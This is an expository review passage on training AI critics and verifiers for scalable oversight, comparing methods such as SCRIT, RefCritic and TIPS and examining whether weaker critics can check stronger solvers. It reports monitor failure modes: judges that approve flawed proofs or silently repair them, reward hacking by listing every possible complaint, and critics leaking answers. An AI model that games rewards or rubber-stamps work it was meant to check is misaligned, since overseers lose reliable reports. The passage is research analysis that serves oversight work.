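Tang and colleagues designed SCRIT to reduce rubber-stamping without using a stronger model to write the critiques. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes its own training data, using a correct solution from another solver as a reference. They call this a contrastive critic. It works in four stages. The model first reads the reference and writes down the key concepts, critical steps and likely mistakes. For the cosine problem, it might list the sign in the symmetry formula as a likely mistake. It then uses this analysis to write the three parts of a structured critique in order: comments on each step, the conclusion and the correction.

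For a sound solution, the reference is a different solution that also has the right answer.

Next, the same model checks the correction without the reference. Tang and colleagues keep the critique only if the model finds no error in the correction. This filter is a strange choice, because they had found that a model judging without a reference tends to approve solutions uncritically. The filter also doesn't directly compare the corrected answer with the known one. It probably works as well as it does because the model has just seen a correct solution when it writes the correction, so most corrections are right anyway.

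Finally, they train the model to produce the three parts of the critique from the problem and the solution alone, without the reference.

Tang and colleagues started with 452,000 problems. Seven models each wrote one solution per problem, and the team kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. This gave about 665,000 problem-solution pairs, of which 342,000 (51.4%) passed the model's check. They trained on 170,000 of these, half with right solutions and half with wrong ones.

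| Test | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions (%) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Correcting a mixture of right and wrong solutions (%) | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Correcting Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions (%) | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Joint F1 for location and correction | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

Training improved the critic's results on wrong solutions in all eight sets of questions. On the mixture, most of the gain came from one set, MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose by 22.6 points. Without that set, the average gain would be 1.8 points instead of 4.4. If the wrong solutions in the mixture resemble those in the first test, the critic preserved about three-quarters of the right solutions both before and after training, so it improved only at correcting errors.

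After training, the model scored 62.9% on its own solutions, still slightly below the 64.0% that Qwen2.5-72B scored in the RealCritic tests by answering the questions directly. The joint F1 improved by 7 to 11 points on each part of ProcessBench, but by less than one point on PRM800K.

### What the reference contributes

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of writing the training critiques, using the same problems and solutions. A direct critic sees only the problem and the solution. A bug-injection critic first inserts an error into a correct solution and then critiques the result. The first column below is the average of the three correction tests:

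| Source of training critiques | Correction accuracy (%) | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Direct critic | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Bug-injection critic | 49.0 | Unstable |
| Contrastive critic | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Training raised SCRIT's joint F1 by more than seven points with reference solutions, but by less than one point without them. Nearly all of its improvement at locating and correcting errors therefore depends on having correct solutions.

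Training on injected bugs made the model worse at correction than it was before training. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the bugs, which were mostly slips such as basic arithmetic errors or confused variables. The subtle bugs that people inserted for CriticGPT were much more useful.

But more realistic bugs may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions that contained an inserted error, followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They designed the multiplication errors to resemble the models' real ones, and at least 95% of a sample of real errors also appeared among 10,000 injected ones.

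The models learned to recognise the injected errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. A natural error is one the model found plausible in its original context, and inserting the same error elsewhere doesn't reproduce that plausibility. These tests measured self-correction in very small models, so a critic of other models' work might learn more from injected errors.

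Tang and colleagues also varied one part of SCRIT at a time, with 10,000 training examples:

- **No check of the correction.** Correction accuracy fell by 0.8 points and joint F1 by 3.0. The check helps, but much less than the reference does.
- **Only GSM8K and MATH problems.** Both scores fell by 1.4 points.
- **Easier or harder problems.** Favouring problems on which the seven solvers gave fewer different answers raised joint F1 by 2.1 points. Favouring those with more different answers lowered it by 2.1.
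- **More right or wrong solutions.** When three-quarters of the solutions were wrong, joint F1 rose by 0.8 points. When three-quarters were right, it fell by 2.1.
- **Solutions from a single model.** The choice of model made a difference of at most one point.

The smallest of these differences could easily be noise. Model size had a larger effect. After training, joint F1 was 12.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 29.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 45.1 for a 72-billion-parameter model. Each of three rounds of SCRIT brought further gains.

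### Does SCRIT work without external supervision?

The first version of the SCRIT paper, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, described the method as "genuine self-evolution", and the later version still says the method needs no external supervision. That is true of the critiques, which no person or stronger model writes, but the method also needs a known answer to every training problem and at least one correct solution. Both contain information the critic couldn't reliably produce by itself.

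Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model, produced the answers by solving the problems with the help of tools. A separate reward model scored its solutions, and Tang and colleagues accepted the answers from solutions that scored above a threshold. When people checked 100 of these problems, about 85% of the answers were right. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

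If the answer key contains a wrong answer, solutions that share it become references, and a solution with the right answer counts as flawed. The model may then invent an error in sound reasoning to explain why the solution differs from the reference. The later check will catch some of these cases, but it depends on the same model.

The data also becomes scarce as problems get harder. In GSM8K, 91.8% of pairs passed the correction check, compared with only 27.1% of Olympiad-level pairs. The pass rate was 15.5% for problems where all seven solvers had given different answers. The remaining Olympiad-level critiques probably concern the easier Olympiad-level problems, since the model had to both write and verify each correction. SCRIT produces the least training data for problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, which is where scalable oversight is mainly needed.

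Tang and colleagues reply that SCRIT uses reference solutions only to create training data, that it never needs correct critiques, and that the finished critic works without references. This is a reasonable defence if critics can learn on problems with known answers and apply the skill to problems without them. Some evidence suggests they can. Training mostly on easier problems raised the joint F1 on Omni-MATH from 20.0 to 27.8, and training on mathematics raised correction accuracy on a mixture of right and wrong science solutions from 52.8% to 61.4%. On GPQA, the hardest of the science sets, correction accuracy fell slightly, from 31.1% to 29.5%.

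All of these tests use questions with known answers, and most of the science questions are multiple-choice. The tests don't show whether the skill carries over to a research plan or a long proof that nobody can check. SCRIT also relies on an answer key for training, which the term "self-evolution" leaves out.

### Training solvers on critiques

Critiques can also be used to train a model meant only to solve problems. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o critique 50,000 solutions of mixed quality, mostly to mathematics and science questions from the web. They trained models to write these critiques, then tested the models on solving problems directly.

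Training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training it on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions gave 50.4%. Longer training texts explain little of the advantage, because shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. The advantage over the best ordinary training ranged from 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B to 10.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. A follow-up, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), applies the method to many candidate solutions of a single problem.

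Wang, Yue and Chen didn't filter critiques by whether they led to a correction that worked, and about 20% of the 50 they checked by hand had mistakes, such as missed errors or imprecise explanations. Solvers trained on the critiques improved anyway. Models that critiqued and revised their own answers at test time did worse than when they answered directly. A solver can therefore learn a lot from critiques that are too unreliable for supervision, so its improvement is weak evidence that the critiques were good.

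A more targeted approach uses the location of the error. In a pilot in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), Olmo-3-7B-Think was given verified solutions to four logic puzzles and critiqued its failed attempts at them. Training then concentrated on the part of each attempt where the critique had placed the error. The model had failed all 64 attempts at each puzzle. It learned to solve one puzzle with ordinary reinforcement learning, and two of the other three when trained with the critiques. With four puzzles and one run of each method, this is only an early sign that locating an error can help when a solver never succeeds and so has no right answers to learn from.

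## What should reinforcement learning reward in a critic?

A critic trained on filtered examples imitates them, including the bad critiques that pass the filter. In reinforcement learning, the critic instead writes several critiques of the same solution, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely.

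The critic learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be careful checking. As before, the critic gives a verdict y, a location j and a correction t. Let y* be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, j* the labelled first error, and a the right answer to the problem. The main options are:

| What earns the reward | Formula | What training needs | Shortcuts it permits |
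|---|---|---|---|
| The exact location | 1[j = j*] | Step labels | Naming the right step for a false reason |
| The verdict | 1[y = y*] | Known answers | Guessing, or comparing final answers without reading the steps |
| A correction that works | 1[ans(t) = a] | Known answers | Solving the problem afresh, or changing nothing when most solutions are right |
| A mix | 1[y = y*] + λ · 1[ans(t) = a] | Known answers | Solving the problem afresh and basing the verdict on the result |

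Here λ sets how much the correction counts. The location is much harder to guess than the verdict.

### Rewarding the location

*DeepCritic* describes a critic trained this way. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 long critiques that judge each step twice. They kept a critique only if its second judgement of every step matched the human labels in PRM800K. The data includes many cases of a critic overturning its own approval, because about 14% of the wrong steps (565 of 4,100) had been approved in the first judgement.

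The critic then earned 1 for the right index, or for answering −1 on a sound solution, and 0 otherwise:

| Stage of training | Average F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 |
| After the example critiques | 52.4 |
| After rewards based on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions | 61.9 |
| After rewards based on 40,700 human-labelled solutions | 66.3 |

The example critiques produced most of the improvement. The human labels' advantage of about four points is hard to interpret because there were almost three times as many human labels as automatic ones. The automatic labels came from sampled continuations, under an unusually strict rule. A step counted as the first error only if every continuation from that step and later steps failed, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. This should remove many wrong labels, but the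 procedure never labels a solution as flawed if its answer is right. The automatic version also depends indirectly on human labels, through the choice of example critiques.

Rewarding the exact location can make a critic too lenient when it is unsure where an error is. Suppose a solution has a 40% chance of being sound, and each of four steps has a 15% chance of containing the first error. Answering −1 (no error) earns the most on average, even though the solution is probably flawed.

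### Rewarding the correction

A correction-based reward needs no step labels. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic of computer code learns from whether the program revised with its help passes its tests. *Critique-RL* compares three rewards of this kind on GSM8K, with a fixed solver revising its answer after reading the critique:

- **Second answer:** 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
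- **Change:** the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
- **Repair:** 1 for making a wrong answer right, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The original answer is fixed before the critic writes anything, so for any given solution, training depends only on how much more reward a right revision gets than a wrong one. This difference is always 1 for the second-answer and change rewards, so the critic should learn the same thing from either. For the repair reward, the difference is 1 if the original answer was wrong and 0.2 if it was right.

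The results fit this analysis. The second-answer and change rewards both produced an overly cautious critic, which turned fewer right answers wrong but corrected hardly any more wrong ones. The repair reward produced a bolder critic, which corrected more wrong answers but still turned too many right ones wrong. With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

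*Critique-RL* therefore rewards only the verdict at first, then adds the second-answer reward to the verdict reward. This improved Qwen2.5-7B by 9.0% on the kinds of tasks used in training and 5.7% on others.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, use a similar mix. The solver writes eight revised solutions from each critique, and the reward is

1[y = y*] + λ · (share of the eight revisions that are right),

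where the second part counts only if the original solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. The critic therefore can't earn the correction reward by approving solutions that were already right. The formula does favour rejection slightly. If λ is 1 and a fifth of revisions succeed, rejecting a solution pays more on average once the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 45%, instead of 50%.

The researchers added the correction reward because training on example critiques had improved the critic's verdicts while barely helping the solver. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the share of right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Even the better verdicts may not have involved much checking, because the solver was right on only 14.4% of these problems. A critic that rejected every solution would have been right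 about 86% of the time on a representative sample.

To save computing, the researchers first trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for 300. The solver and the critic in this comparison both started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the figures are the solver's accuracy after one revision:

| How the critic was trained | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
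| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Example critiques only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then verdict and correction | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the correction reward adds 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the verdict.

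RefCritic's critics also became better at locating errors, although their training used no step labels. On ProcessBench, training raised the score of the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 49.7 to 68.0, and that of the critic based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, from 68.8 to 77.1. Another language model extracted the step number from each written critique. The critiques also became much longer, growing from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen2.5 critic, which makes it more likely that they actually check each step.

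Critics may help the solver partly by working out the answer and passing it on. *DeepCritic* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when used as a critic, often continued past the first error to the correct answer despite instructions to stop. Tang and colleagues screened their example critiques for leaked answers, but the reward doesn't penalise leaks.

### Rewarding the change of answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, apply similar rewards to a model that reconsiders its own answer. The model answers a science question, receives a stock message that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. The message contains no information about the problem. The rewards are:

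| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The penalty of 1.0 is meant to stop the model from abandoning a right answer just because somebody questions it. The reward for a right second answer is 1.6 higher than for a wrong one if the first answer was right, and 1.1 higher if the first answer was wrong. So the reward puts more weight on keeping right answers than on correcting wrong ones, unlike the repair reward in *Critique-RL*.

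Across benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science, average "critic accuracy" rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. In this paper, critic accuracy means the percentage of second answers that are right, and the model doesn't have to locate an error.

The smaller model improved by changing its answers much more often. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it corrected a wrong answer on 19.1% of questions, up from 0.3%. But it also changed a right answer to a wrong one on 5.5% of questions, up from 1.4%, despite the penalty. Its first answer was right on only about 38% of questions, so it had many more answers to correct than to spoil. A model that corrected the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled the same share of its right ones would lose accuracy by reconsidering if its first answers were right more than about two-thirds of the time.

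Part of the gain came from a separately trained model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final choice. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this step accounts for 2.6 of the 10.2 points gained.

When Xu and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the second answer, accuracy didn't improve (45.4% before and 45.0% after). Distinguishing the four cases in the reward raised it to 50.1%. They attribute the gain to rewards that differ more between attempts at the same question. That explanation is incomplete, because many of the added differences depend only on whether the first answer was right, which the second answer can't change. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

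### Rewarding only the verdict

Rewarding only the verdict looks like the worst choice, because with just two possible verdicts, a critic can be right without sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro often made the right choice but gave a flawed critique (26% by the paper's measure), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more often (34%). Right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare when models solved mathematics problems, but a critic's verdict on a solution is more like a choice between two responses than a numerical answer, so it is much easier to guess.

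Their remedy is to give an extra reward when the main points of the critique match those in a human critique of the same responses. The measure also has to penalise irrelevant points, because rewarding only the share of human points that the critique covered led to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). A critic could do this by listing every complaint it can think of.

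In mathematics, however, rewarding only the verdict has worked surprisingly well. In Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), the model reasons about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is right. Only this last prediction affects the reward. But training adjusts the whole response, so careful checking also becomes more likely if it tends to produce better predictions. Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 mathematics solutions and, separately, on 2,905 agent traces.

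| Model | ProcessBench F1, before and after | AgentProcessBench first-error accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 |

The gains depended on written reasoning. When the instruct model had to give its labels without reasoning first, its ProcessBench score rose by only 0.7 points. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gains. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems left the same model's ProcessBench score almost unchanged at 62.8, while TIPS raised the score without improving the model's results on competition problems.

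The method also comes with a theoretical argument. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the model's written reasoning, and R what the model has extracted from the problem and solution before it starts reasoning. Let Pₑ be the share of wrong predictions. H measures uncertainty in bits, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ, and I(Z; Y | R) is the information that the reasoning adds about the steps. Then

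I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), the predictions are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

This doesn't show that the model can locate an error. The lower bound is at most 1 bit, because D has only two values, while identifying one of nine equally likely steps takes about 3.2 bits. A model could satisfy the inequality by solving the problem from scratch and noticing that the answers differ, which shows that some step is wrong but not which one.

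The case for TIPS therefore depends on its results, which include a failure of this kind. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, it quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, which can be detected without step labels.

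Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked 60 critiques by the TIPS-trained instruct model. The model located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those, so its explanation was wrong about a fifth of the time even when it found the right step.

Fan and colleagues say the gains on agent tasks were smaller because an agent's success is less closely tied to whether each step is correct. An agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. The training curves support this explanation. For each point that outcome prediction improved, the critic's ability to locate errors improved less on agent tasks than in mathematics.

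*Stepwise Think-Critique* applies the verdict reward to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that justifies and labels each of its own steps as it solves a problem. Its critiques earn this reward only if the label on the last step matches whether the final answer is right. A separate reward covers the answer. The verdict reward adjusts only the text of the critiques, so it gives the model no incentive to write solutions that are easy to judge, such as obviously wrong ones.

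Adding the critique reward raised the F1 for labelling steps from 46.4 to 67.4. The model caught 57.3% of wrong steps, up from 31.6%, and accepted 85.1% of right ones, down from 93.9%. The reference labels come from GPT-5-mini. These figures cover every step, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores, and the model was too small to reliably give an error index in the format ProcessBench requires. It still approved more than half of its wrong final answers, and writing critiques while solving didn't make its answers more accurate.

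### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also do without known answers. Their unsupervised process reward model (uPRM) proposes a first error for each solution. Its reward is the logarithm of the first-error probability described earlier, which is the probability the language model underlying uPRM assigns to the proposed step being wrong and every step before it being right. That language model scores about 13 solutions together, so the proposed labels for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones.

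uPRM could get a very high reward by giving every solution the same label, either marking the first step wrong or finding no errors. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch receives one of these two labels. But such a penalty cannot correct a mistake that the language model makes consistently, because the reward then favours the same mistake.

uPRM averaged about 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench. Its base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 37 when it marked steps without reasoning, but 49.7 in the RefCritic tests, where it could reason first. Training without labels therefore produced a scorer about as accurate as the base model was when it reasoned in words. RefCritic raised the same base model to 68.0 using known answers and example critiques from a larger reasoning model.

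### What step labels still add

Step labels no longer seem necessary for training capable reasoning models on mathematics problems with known answers. TIPS reached 85.2 on ProcessBench, the highest score among these critics, with only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome.

Models that don't already check steps carefully may still need a reward for locating the error. DeepCritic and the failed TIPS run both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepCritic's location reward raised its score from 52.4 to at least 61.9, while the verdict reward in TIPS eventually made localisation worse. But only DeepCritic had example critiques to learn from, so the difference may not be due to the reward alone. Training a model on those examples and then rewarding only the verdict would test whether it needs the location reward as well as the examples.

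Step labels also mark errors in solutions that reach the right answer, which outcomes can't do. A single verdict reward such as RefCritic's penalises a critic for correctly objecting to such a solution. TIPS reduces this problem by having the model label the steps and the answer separately. Proofs, research plans and many agent tasks may have no final answer to check, but an expert can sometimes still say which step is wrong. Without the step labels in ProcessBench, the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts would have looked like success.

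## Can a weaker critic supervise a stronger solver?

Most of the critics described so far learned from problems with known answers, and SCRIT improved very little without reference solutions. Scalable oversight needs critics for solvers that nobody can check in this way, because they are more capable than the people and models supervising them. The hope that this can work rests on a short argument:

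1. Checking a step is easier than thinking of it.
2. A long argument can be checked one small step at a time.
3. So a critic that could never have produced the argument can still find the mistake in it.

The cosine trace fits this argument well because someone who couldn't have solved the problem can still see that the solver's formula fails at θ = 0. But in other cases, checking a step may require knowledge the critic lacks, the error may lie in how the steps combine, or the critic may share the misconception that caused the error.

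### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, however long it took to fill in. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a more general point: a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was tiny at first, it can stay tiny. One test case in the paper is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes can be very hard to find but are easy to check.

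Facts are usually no easier to check than to state, because both take the same knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and measured how much a solver gains if it keeps trying until a verifier accepts its answer. Gains were largest in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and smaller in matrix multiplication and tests of factual and scientific knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain the matrix result by saying that a matrix product has no quick check, but it can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. So a step may be easy to check only for a critic that knows a quick method.

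Critics often check a solution by solving the problem themselves, even when a quicker check exists. A critic that does this is not much use on problems it can't solve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both solvers and verifiers in *Variation in Verification*. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging other models' solutions, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the best solvers. In 39.1% of the cases where verifiers rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own attempt at it.

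Still, a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at checking proofs. *LeanPRM* describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose problem-solving accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.5% with reinforcement learning, while its accuracy at checking proofs changed by less than a percentage point. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, also reports that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better checking. A weak solver could therefore be a good critic, but matching the strong solvers would be a low standard. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged only 55.8% of flawed proofs correctly when its reasons and the location of the error also had to match the experts'.

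A critic that lacks the relevant knowledge can be worse than no critic. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier questions a solver about its answers to identify those that deserve more confidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, the selected answers were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest. Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, the selected answers were right 27.9 points more often than the rest.

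### Can small checks cover a long argument?

A proof that omits a necessary case may contain no false step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about text in general. It models a checker that reads everything written so far and repairs any deviation before the solver continues. These repairs slow the build-up of errors in text such as computer code, but don't help when quality depends on the whole text, as in creative writing.

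For proofs, the obvious remedy is to check the whole proof as well as each step. In one of the prompts Naik and colleagues developed, the critic has to write down what the problem requires, what the proof establishes, and then any difference between the two. This should catch a missing case, but it loses part of the appeal of checking small steps because the critic has to understand the whole argument.

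### Shared blind spots

Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to notice. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

The similarity between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which belong to the same model family, may also have contributed. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions when the solver's writing resembles their own, and that a verifier from another family usually helps more. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, where models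 must recall facts without answer options, a stronger verifier did help.

Choosing a critic from a different model family may become less effective over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 models and finds that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

Adding critics doesn't solve the problem if they are all fooled by the same answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. For a solver that can make many attempts at a problem, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if

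Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

Suppose a third of wrong answers each fool a judge 75% of the time and the rest never do, while right answers each pass 90% of the time. One judge then accepts 25% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, while a very large panel accepts 33% of wrong answers and 100% of right ones. If half of the answers are right, replacing the judge with the panel lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 78% to 75%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

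### Smaller models grading Olympiad proofs

Naik and colleagues tested whether checking a difficult proof requires a frontier model. They used six models as judges: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). The judges graded model-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems without a reference solution or marking scheme, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human experts' grades.

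Balanced accuracy, averaged over three proof collections and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smaller models also scored up to about 25 points lower on self-consistency.

In this paper, a "false negative" is a flawed proof that the judge accepts, and a "false positive" is a sound proof that it rejects. On average, the smaller models' false negative rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while the false positive rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models therefore did worse almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in three other small judges, which made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

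The strict, step-by-step prompt described earlier nearly eliminated these acceptances, but it also made GPT-5.2 reject sound proofs, which lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, so if GPT-5.2 did no worse on the flawed proofs, the share of sound proofs it accepted must have fallen by about 55 points.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent problem in one place. That would be a serious objection to checking in small steps. But this prompt was also stricter than the others, and the test doesn't separate the effect of strictness from that of working step by step. Their final combination of prompts still includes a step-by-step prompt that tells the judge to flag only genuine mathematical errors, so strictness may have done more harm than the step-by-step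 format.

They read through examples of accepted flawed proofs and found two common patterns:

- **The judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it.** In one case, GPT-OSS-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without looking further into it.
- **The judge repairs the proof without mentioning it.** In another, the same model made up a missing justification and then marked the proof correct.

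On the marble problem, the second kind of judge might read A = 0.8S, substitute the correct A = S/1.2, and continue as if the solver had written that. A prompt called Proof Repair uses this tendency by having the judge identify what changes the proof needs and mark the proof incorrect if it needs any.

Claude Code, an AI coding agent, ran the automated search that produced both Proof Repair and First Error Finder. With the search's 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, where an error counts as found if any prompt led to it. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. The search used these same 140 proofs, so the results probably overstate how well the prompts would work on new ones.

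The number of proofs flagged overstates how well the other models did. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 of the 140 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, but only about 85% of these complaints matched the annotated error. So even with 12 attempts at each proof, Qwen3.5-35B found the real error in about 76, just over half.

Accepting a proof only if all 12 prompts passed it would reject too many sound proofs, since some of the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of them. The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination of prompts that did well on both sound and flawed proofs. The resulting judge runs one general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and it accepts a proof if at least eight of these 12 calls accept it.

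This combination produced the gains reported earlier for Qwen3.5-35B. It made all four open models more accurate and more self-consistent, and brought Qwen3.5-35B roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running the best single prompt 12 times didn't work as well, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt. The benefit seems to come from asking separate questions whose answers go wrong in different ways.

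The frontier models kept an advantage in rejecting flawed proofs, the skill that matters most for oversight. On the largest collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the combined prompts accepted 14% of flawed proofs, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%.

Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't require a frontier model. Their results support this reasonably well as a claim about cost, but are weaker evidence about oversight. The judges differ in size, but nobody measured how many of these problems each could solve, and GPT-OSS-120B may be able to solve many of them. The small judges also had help: a capable coding agent wrote their prompts, and human grades guided the prompt search. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 models on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that even the frontier models have a lot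 of room to improve.

### Weak critics that advise instead of judging

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin and colleagues require less of the weak model, which only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, for example that the answer overlooks a condition. It doesn't have to solve the problem, label the answer or find the error. The strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model answers again.

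A 3.8-billion-parameter critic critiqued Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format. Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B on competition problems from AIME. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

| Test | One attempt, alone (%) | One attempt, with critic (%) | 16 attempts, alone (%) | 16 attempts, with critic (%) |
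|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

Only the single-attempt gain on IFEval is large. The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. The GPQA results for 16 attempts are hard to interpret because each question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Any comment that makes the model vary its answers more could raise this score.

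The experiment also lacks an important comparison with the strong model revising its answer without a critique. Results on IFEval suggest that this would have helped. The researchers selected critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and reused them for all 16 attempts. The strong model still scored 88.0%, compared with 77.8% on its own. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second try.

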